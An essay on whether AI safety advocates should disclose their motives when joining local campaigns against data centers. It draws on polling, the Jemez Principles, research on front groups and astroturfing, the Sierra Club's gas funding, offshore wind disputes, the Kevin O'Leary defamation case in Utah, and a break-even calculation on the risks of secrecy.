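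Several polls also find that people who dislike AI are more opposed to data centers. One is by Public First (2026), a polling company unconnected with Brad Carson's group, though water use was still the critical factor when people chose what kind of data center they would build. The influence could run in either direction. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's energy use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity as a whole.

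The AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter regulation of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters for *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). It found that 57% would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules. If the same data center came with "safety guardrails", 38% would keep it out and 47% would accept it. This drop may not show that AI is the real grievance, because ARI's respondents were also willing to accept a data center when the conditions were about electricity and public review. People may just prefer a data center with rules to one without, whatever the rules cover.

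One piece of Masley's own evidence failed in much the same way. He cited a survey in which support for a data center appeared to rise by 31 points when people learned that it would recycle its water. A reader pointed out that the pollsters had calculated this figure by subtracting the 6% who said the information made them less supportive from the 37% who said it made them more supportive. Masley withdrew the claim, because people can feel "more supportive" and still be opposed.

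The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that people have a different hidden motive, which is that complaining about water is a safe way to feel morally superior. It cites their refusal to change their minds as evidence, but people also refuse because they distrust whoever is correcting them. One reader who replied to Masley suggested that secrecy agreements between developers and local officials had given people good reason for that distrust.

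Masley is probably right about most objectors. The surveys also suggest that AI matters somewhat to many of them and a great deal to a minority. That minority might well be glad to hear an advocate say "AI frightens me" at a meeting. But they may not share the advocate's fear, since Gallup's categories would include someone worried about jobs or tired of computer-generated pictures.

The belief that everyone is secretly worried about AI is both convenient and risky for the advocate, because it lets the advocate treat a settlement the residents want as one they only think they want. An advocate who suspects that the residents' real concern is AI can mention it and see who agrees.

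### What community groups demanded in 1990 and 1996

Environmental organizations have already faced a dispute over outsiders who speak for local people. In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenants Leadership Development Project, based in Louisiana, wrote to the large national organizations known as the Group of Ten, which included the Sierra Club. In March the SouthWest Organizing Project, from Albuquerque, New Mexico, sent them a letter signed by more than 100 community leaders. The two groups accused the organizations of racism in their hiring and policies. They said the organizations claimed to represent communities of color but supported measures that affected those communities' land and work without consulting them.

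The SouthWest letter demanded that the organizations stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and not resume until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. It called for these staff to work at every level, including in decision-making positions.

In December 1996, about 40 activists met in Jemez, New Mexico, to discuss trade and globalization, and agreed on six principles for working together. Under the Jemez Principles, groups should be inclusive, organize from the bottom up, let people speak for themselves, work in solidarity, build just relationships and change their own habits. Under the third, spokespeople should answer to those directly affected, and organizations should "clarify their roles, and who they represent". The fifth requires clarity about decision-making and "sharing strategies". The Sierra Club later adopted the principles.

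These rules would allow an AI safety advocate to work for the county campaign, but not to speak for it without answering to its members. The advocate also couldn't privately plan to reject every offer, because that would be a strategy the advocate hadn't shared. The principles also suggest that the people who will live beside the building should decide how to answer the company, after hearing from anyone they like.

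The comparison is limited because the 1990 letters were about race and about rich organizations with paid staff in Washington. A single volunteer in a county hall has nothing like that power, although a national AI safety group with wealthy donors might. The harm described in the letters didn't depend on secrecy, since the Group of Ten made no effort to hide what they wanted. An advocate who is open about fearing AI but then takes over the meeting has therefore still ignored the letters' demand about who decides.

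AI safety advocates have no special claim to decide whether a county should accept dry cooling and $2 million a year, even if AI directly affects everyone on Earth. An advocate might argue that because of this effect they are speaking for themselves under the Jemez Principles, which is a fair argument to make at a congressional hearing about AI.

### Whether the residents would be better off without the help

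Residents also use outsiders. They accept free help from a groundwater expert and advice about zoning, and few of them worry about whether the campaign helps the advocate's cause. Such mutual use is ordinary in politics and can be decent when both sides know about it. The organizer Astra Taylor, for example, told Democracy Now! that people in local fights are using an "industry chokepoint" to raise questions about who governs AI. A town that works with someone who says this on a national broadcast has little basis for complaining later that it didn't know about her wider aims.

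It is also patronizing to assume that people in a small county can't handle an ally with an agenda. They already deal with developers, politicians and relatives who have agendas, and they can decide for themselves that a person who fears human extinction is odd but useful. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI safety advocates should stay out of local campaigns altogether, but it is a poor defense of silence, because people can't choose an ally sensibly if the ally has hidden the fact most likely to affect their choice.

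The hardest reply is that without the advocate's help, the residents may face the company's lawyers alone and get no offer at all. Wertheimer discussed a similar puzzle, which he called the nonworseness claim. If it is permissible to ignore someone, it seems strange that helping them on terms they accept, and from which they benefit, could be worse. The advocate had no duty to travel to the county, so it is hard to see how turning up with a groundwater expert and a private motive could be worse than staying at home.

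Joining for other reasons often doesn't exploit local residents. Even an advocate who keeps those reasons quiet and only finds the campaign an expert has probably left residents better off. But this defense requires that residents consent and actually benefit, and both conditions can fail when the campaign negotiates a settlement. Residents who turn down a good offer on the advice of someone who secretly opposes a settlement may end up worse off than if the advocate had never come. And if the advocate hadn't volunteered to negotiate, the campaign might have sent someone else, such as a retired accountant who lived next to the site.

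Disclosure might still hurt the residents. They could decide that the advocate is a crank and send them away, then lose a hearing they would have won with expert help. The advocate could reduce that loss by giving the residents the groundwater expert's phone number anyway.

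## What hidden motives do to trust when they come out

Suppose the resident in the county example never mentions AI. A week before the vote, the company's lawyer finds an old blog post in which the resident calls data centers the best place to slow AI down, and reads it aloud at the hearing. The resident's figures on electricity bills are no less accurate than before, but the neighbors may no longer want to hear them from this person.

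Nobody appears to have run an experiment on a case like this. The closest research is about companies that hide behind friendly-sounding organizations, and hiding that way is worse than keeping quiet about a worry.

### Front groups before and after exposure

A front group is an organization that hides who is behind it or what its backers want. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested three real front groups on 204 students. The National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, whose sponsors included Merck, opposed federal control of drug prices. Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included Pepsi-Cola, opposed government rules on litter. The researchers assigned each student a group whose real position the student disagreed with.

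The experiment took four weeks. In the first, students gave their opinions. In the second, some read a warning about front groups and the rest read an unrelated article. In the third, everyone read a press release based on the group's own website, and in the fourth, a news story that exposed the sponsor and what it wanted. These are the average scores on scales from 1 to 7:

| | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
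|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press releases shifted opinion on the issue, but exposure undid most of that effect and left both the group and its sponsor less credible than they were at the start. If the same holds in the county, the neighbors might go on opposing the data center but stop trusting the resident.

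Every student read the exposé, so there was no comparison group that read the press release and then something harmless. Some of the recovery in support for government action could be the press release's effect wearing off after a week. That wouldn't explain why credibility fell well below its starting point. Pfau and colleagues also point out that students have less settled opinions than older people, and that people read a booklet they are handed more carefully than they would a newspaper.

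The second week's warning about fake groups helped a little. After the press release, support for government action was 5.45 among students who had read the warning and 5.13 among the others. The researchers had made up the group that issued it, "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility". A developer could use the same method by warning a county about outsiders with hidden agendas before anyone has found any.

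Exposure should be less damaging for the resident than for these front groups, whose names suggested the opposite of what they wanted. The resident wants the project stopped and says so, and no company is paying the resident. But the neighbors may take the discovery more personally than the students did, because they have been making leaflets with the resident for months, while the students had no relationship with the National Wetlands Coalition.

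### Fake grassroots campaigns

According to *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), the word "astroturfing" dates to 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen received a pile of letters against a tax on alcohol. He said that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. The word now refers to campaigns that hide their sponsors and claim to come from the public.

DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* describes an experiment in which Charles Cho and colleagues built websites about global warming, some modeled on industry-backed "astroturf" groups and others on real grassroots groups, and showed them to more than 200 undergraduates. Students who used the astroturf sites became less certain about what causes global warming than those who used the grassroots sites. In *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, Lock and Seele (2017) studied how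 people judge astroturf groups when they know the groups are astroturf. Participants read short descriptions of lobbying and rated an astroturf group as barely trustworthy or authentic.

A fake movement can persuade people who don't know it is fake, and people who do know think badly of it. These results don't apply well to the resident, who is a local person with a real objection. They would apply almost directly to an AI safety group that paid five people from out of state to pose as worried neighbors at the hearing.

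### Noticing an attempt to persuade

Research on salespeople is closer to the resident's position because it is about one person's motive. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and reinterpret what a speaker is doing once they recognize a tactic. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested part of this in 2000 with stories about a sales clerk who compliments a shopper. Readers found the clerk less sincere when the compliment came before the purchase than after it, when the clerk had nothing left to gain. Distracted readers were less likely to notice the motive unless it was obvious.

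Neighbors at a crowded hearing can easily miss a resident's hidden motive for opposing a data center. They have more time to think afterwards, when someone tells them why the resident came, and may then reconsider six months of friendly remarks and wonder what the purpose of each was.

However, a resident who announces a motive can also make people suspicious, so this research isn't simply an argument for openness. Announcing a motive can even make a speaker behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An advocate who has said "I'm mainly here about AI" might similarly feel free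 to push harder on bills.

#### Unlikely allies

Speakers are often more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded people more when he called for stronger courts than when he called for weaker ones. In Adam Berinsky's experiments on the false rumor that the 2010 US health care law would create "death panels", the most effective correction came from a Republican, who had no partisan reason to defend the law.

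Robin Phinney, a political scientist who studied lobbying on American social policy, argues that groups gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves, partly because legislators take a varied coalition as a sign of broad support. This only works if legislators can see that the partners differ, so an AI safety advocate who passes for one more person worried about water makes the coalition larger but no more varied in their eyes.

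These studies suggest that the resident could make better use of their unusual motive by openly conceding points that hurt their own side. If they say "I want this building stopped, and I'm telling you it won't drain your wells," the neighbors have a good reason to believe them about the electricity bills too. This is a guess based on experiments about criminals and rumors, and the resident could still lose more trust because of the motive than they gain by being candid.

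### The Sierra Club's gas money

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club took more than $25 million from the gas industry for its Beyond Coal campaign. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, according to the TIME report that the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) quotes. Chesapeake was one of the country's biggest gas drillers and relied heavily on fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release gas.

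The Sierra Club and Chesapeake both sincerely wanted less coal. The club's leaders at the time thought gas was safer and cleaner, as The World reported, and Chesapeake wanted to sell gas to the power market that coal dominated. Michael Brune, who became the club's executive director in 2010, later wrote that they "shared at least one common purpose", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty*. This was a case of convergence, except that the club's members and the public didn't know Chesapeake was the partner.

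The arrangement became harder to defend as fracking spread and some of the club's chapters fought it. Brune ended the arrangement in 2010 and turned down another $30 million. He later explained that chapters and volunteers depended on the club to support them against any polluting industry. The public found out only about two years after he ended it, when TIME published the story on February 2, 2012. Brune then gave his account in the San Francisco Chronicle.

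The exposure mostly hurt people who hadn't made the decision. Adams (2012) reported in *Not so strange bedfellows* that some longtime members felt betrayed and that local chapters had spent years pressing the leadership. (Adams was writing for a nuclear industry society's blog, and nuclear power competes with gas.) The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, also planned to question Chesapeake's CEO, McClendon, at the company's 2012 shareholder meeting. One of its questions, in *CEO of Chesapeake Energy to Be Questioned About $26 Million Gift* (2012), was whether he had given the coal industry a reason to pay for a campaign against gas.

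Beyond Coal itself survived. It also had a publicly known donor, Bloomberg Philanthropies, which had announced a grant to expand the campaign from 15 states to 45. Members who disliked Michael Bloomberg's opinions could read the announcement and complain.

It is hard to say how much of the anger was about secrecy. Many members would have objected to gas money even if the club had announced it in advance, but then they could have objected before the club spent it. The resident in the county example has no donor, so people who learn of the hidden motive should feel less betrayed. The closest parallel is the two years after 2010, when the club had stopped taking gas money but still hadn't told its members about it. A resident who quietly drops the AI cause halfway through a campaign would be in the same position.

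### Offshore wind and its opponents

In the offshore wind dispute, outsiders with a commercial interest helped local people, most of whom had sincere complaints. From about 2021, groups in coastal towns from Massachusetts to Delaware and beyond campaigned against planned wind farms, arguing that they would harm whales, fishing and the view. Some of their help came from organizations with fossil fuel ties. The Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware think tank that had received oil industry money, set up a coalition of local opponents. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which has had oil and gas donors, sued the government on behalf of fishing businesses to stop Vineyard Wind, a project off Massachusetts.

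Much of this was on the public record. The Texas foundation's lawyers put their names on the lawsuit, and tax filings showed some of the donations. But someone who heard a neighbor talk about dead whales at a town meeting couldn't easily tell who had supplied the argument or the lawyer. Journalists pieced the connections together, as did researchers at Brown University, who published a map of them in 2023 called *Against the Wind*. They mostly traced help in kind, such as legal work, speakers and talking points, and didn't show that oil companies were generally paying the local groups.

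The whale argument resembles the claim about the wells. The federal fisheries agency has said there is no known link between offshore wind surveys and the deaths of large whales. Many local people believed there was a link, while a think tank that mainly wanted less competition for fossil fuels had little reason to check whether they were right.

Here too, the exposure hurt local people, because groups that had never taken oil money had to deny being fronts. Green Oceans, a Rhode Island group, said it had no fossil fuel funding, and in 2025 its lawyers demanded that Brown University withdraw research about it and threatened to complain to the university's funders. The backers seem to have lost very little. They got most of what they could have hoped for in January 2025, when President Trump stopped new leasing for offshore wind in federal waters.

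That counts against the claim that hidden motives always backfire. Exposure hurts people who need to be trusted later. An oil donor doesn't need a fishing town's trust, but AI safety advocates need people to trust them because they are making a much stranger claim than the one about whales.

### Hidden-motive charges in 2026

People on several sides of the AI dispute accuse their opponents of not meaning what they say. The accusation most relevant to advocates comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he writes that he respects the intellectual honesty of someone who sincerely fears extinction, even though he deeply disagrees. He worries instead about organizations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI", and he cites a large British message test in which messages about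 extinction did badly.

Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself, but it becomes dishonest when the winning message is one the advocate rejects. An advocate with four true arguments has to choose which to put on the leaflet, and Ng would presumably let a company test its advertisements. Ng himself alleges hidden motives when he says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, and big AI companies spread fear of AI, to hold back competitors. Still, his letter is useful evidence, because in it a committed opponent offers more respect to people who state the unpopular reason than to people who look for a popular one.

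In *The Anti-Data Center Hysteria Is a Foreign-Funded Repeat*, amuse makes the charge more crudely, calling the opposition "engineered sentiment" partly because two political groups had found in a survey that utility costs were an effective message. But the message may have been effective because people were already worried about their bills.

#### The claim that China is behind the backlash

President Trump has said of the data center backlash that "a big part of it is China." In August, Masley reviewed the reports behind such claims in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found little to support them. One report counted $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups that oppose data centers. The donors were in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark, and most had been giving to climate and progressive causes for a decade or more. The Bitcoin Policy Institute gives a larger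 figure, $2 billion, but that is also mostly general giving by European donors. Of 231 organizations that signed a letter calling for a national moratorium, Masley found two with loose ties to a network aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

He doesn't say there is nothing to it. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which shares some leaders with that network, led a campaign that collected 20,000 signatures and got permits paused. OpenAI also banned accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company, that had used ChatGPT to write posts about data centers and electricity prices. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the debate already existed and that the company saw no sign the operation had succeeded, according to NPR.

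Newer evidence is similar. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that the social media platform X had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. This shows that somebody tried to influence the debate, which is much less than the headline suggests.

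AI safety advocates have already been accused of hidden motives. On April 29, Senator Sanders held a public panel on the existential threat from AI with Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, two Chinese researchers well known in the field. Masley recounts that the Bitcoin Policy Institute called it "the culmination of an influence campaign," although Sanders's bill would stop exports of advanced chips to China unless it adopted comparable safeguards. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, also reported criticism of the panel from the tech industry's allies. Nobody on the panel was hiding a fear of AI, so being open about a motive doesn't stop someone else from inventing another.

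False arguments make it easier to accuse a campaign of hidden motives. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* describes the thousandfold error in a water figure from *Empire of AI* and soon turns to foreign influence. The error has nothing to do with China, but a reader who has just learned that a famous number was wrong will more readily believe that someone planted it.

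#### Two groups in Utah

The best-documented false charge came from Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build a very large data center in Box Elder County, Utah. On May 11, 2026, he said on Fox Business that his team had found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit with revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, and Elevate Strategies, a political consulting firm. According to the complaint by Alliance for a Better Utah and others (2026), he repeated such claims in at least ten media appearances and called them "irrefutable fact."

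On June 25, after receiving a legal demand, O'Leary posted that he had no evidence that China funded the groups or the people he had named. The groups and their founders sued him and Fox News in July. They allege lost income, severe distress and continuing threats to their safety, but no court has yet tested these claims. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab", and Fox said it had corrected the record on every program involved (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*). Another Utahn has since sued too (KSL, *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*).

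O'Leary defended himself in September by arguing that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his words as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). At least one viewer, a Utah state senator who had shared the claim, seems to have done so. The senator apologized and said, "I was duped."

The accusation didn't rescue the project. O'Leary halved its planned area in June, and the president of the state senate and two county commissioners who had supported the project lost their primaries. Masley thinks the accusation inflamed the opposition, and Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video mocking it. So the false accusation may have helped the campaign, though it hurt the people accused. One of them, Joshua Kanter, had made no public statement about the data center.

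#### The attack on effective altruism

The Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism. In September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The movement publishes its views at length, so the administration is mostly trying to make a known association embarrassing rather than exposing a secret. The attacks don't seem to have calmed fears about AI. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though the poll can't show what effect the attacks had.

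For a resident who belongs to the movement, this makes it harder to be open, especially in a county that voted for Trump. It also makes being found out more damaging. It is uncomfortable to say "I give to some effective altruist charities, and you may have heard bad things about them," but saying it early in the campaign is easier than having the company's lawyer reveal it months later.

### Whether false charges harm residents

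An entirely false accusation can still harm residents. The people O'Leary named allege the most serious harm, but the whole county is also harmed if officials decide that complaints about noise or bills come from Beijing and stop answering them. Organizers then have to spend time proving that nobody is paying them.

A real hidden motive makes accusations like O'Leary's more damaging to everyone else in the campaign. "Nobody here has a secret agenda" is a good reply to him, and the neighbors can give it sincerely. If it then turns out that one speaker was motivated by concerns about AI all along, the reply was false, and people who believed the wilder accusation will feel half right. The speaker's motive has nothing to do with China, but few people casually following the story will make that distinction.

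A lawsuit can also expose a hidden motive. O'Leary's lawyer said the plaintiffs had put their "operations, funding, and coordination squarely at issue", and that he looked forward to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. A campaign that sues over a false accusation may have to hand over messages in which a member explained their real motive.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advocate gains 10 units by keeping quiet about AI and loses 60 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is *p*, silence is worth 10 − 60*p* on average. At a 5% chance, the advocate gains 7 units on average. The advocate breaks even at one in six and loses on average above that, with a loss of 8 units at 30%.

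Whether secrecy helps depends on how large the loss from exposure is relative to the gain from hiding the motive, and the front-group experiment gives one rough example of that ratio. The groups gained 0.37 points of credibility from their press releases and lost 0.97 when the students learned the truth. At that ratio, secrecy lowers credibility on average once the chance of exposure exceeds about 38%. On the issue itself, the groups gained 0.26 points and lost only 0.21, so they kept a small gain even though exposure was certain. Points on a questionnaire aren't votes, but the contrast makes sense. Someone who will later ask the same neighbors to believe that AI could kill them has much more to lose from exposure after the vote than someone who cares only about stopping one building.

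The sum also leaves out other advocates. If ten advocates in the state stay silent, each with a 3% chance of exposure, each is 8.2 units ahead when considered separately. But one exposure might discredit all ten if they belong to the same movement. The chance of at least one exposure is about 26%, so each would then face an expected loss of nearly 16 units for a gain of 10. Silence can therefore be a bad policy for the group even when it looks sensible to each advocate.

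The calculation also omits who else would be harmed if the motive came out. At the Sierra Club it was the chapters, and in the county it would be an organizer who had vouched for the resident. An advocate who counts only their own 60 units will take risks that the neighbors would refuse if asked.

Finally, the calculation includes the harm from deception only when somebody discovers it. If residents turn down the company's $2 million a year because they trusted an adviser who would have rejected any offer, they lose the money whether or not they ever learn the adviser's motive.
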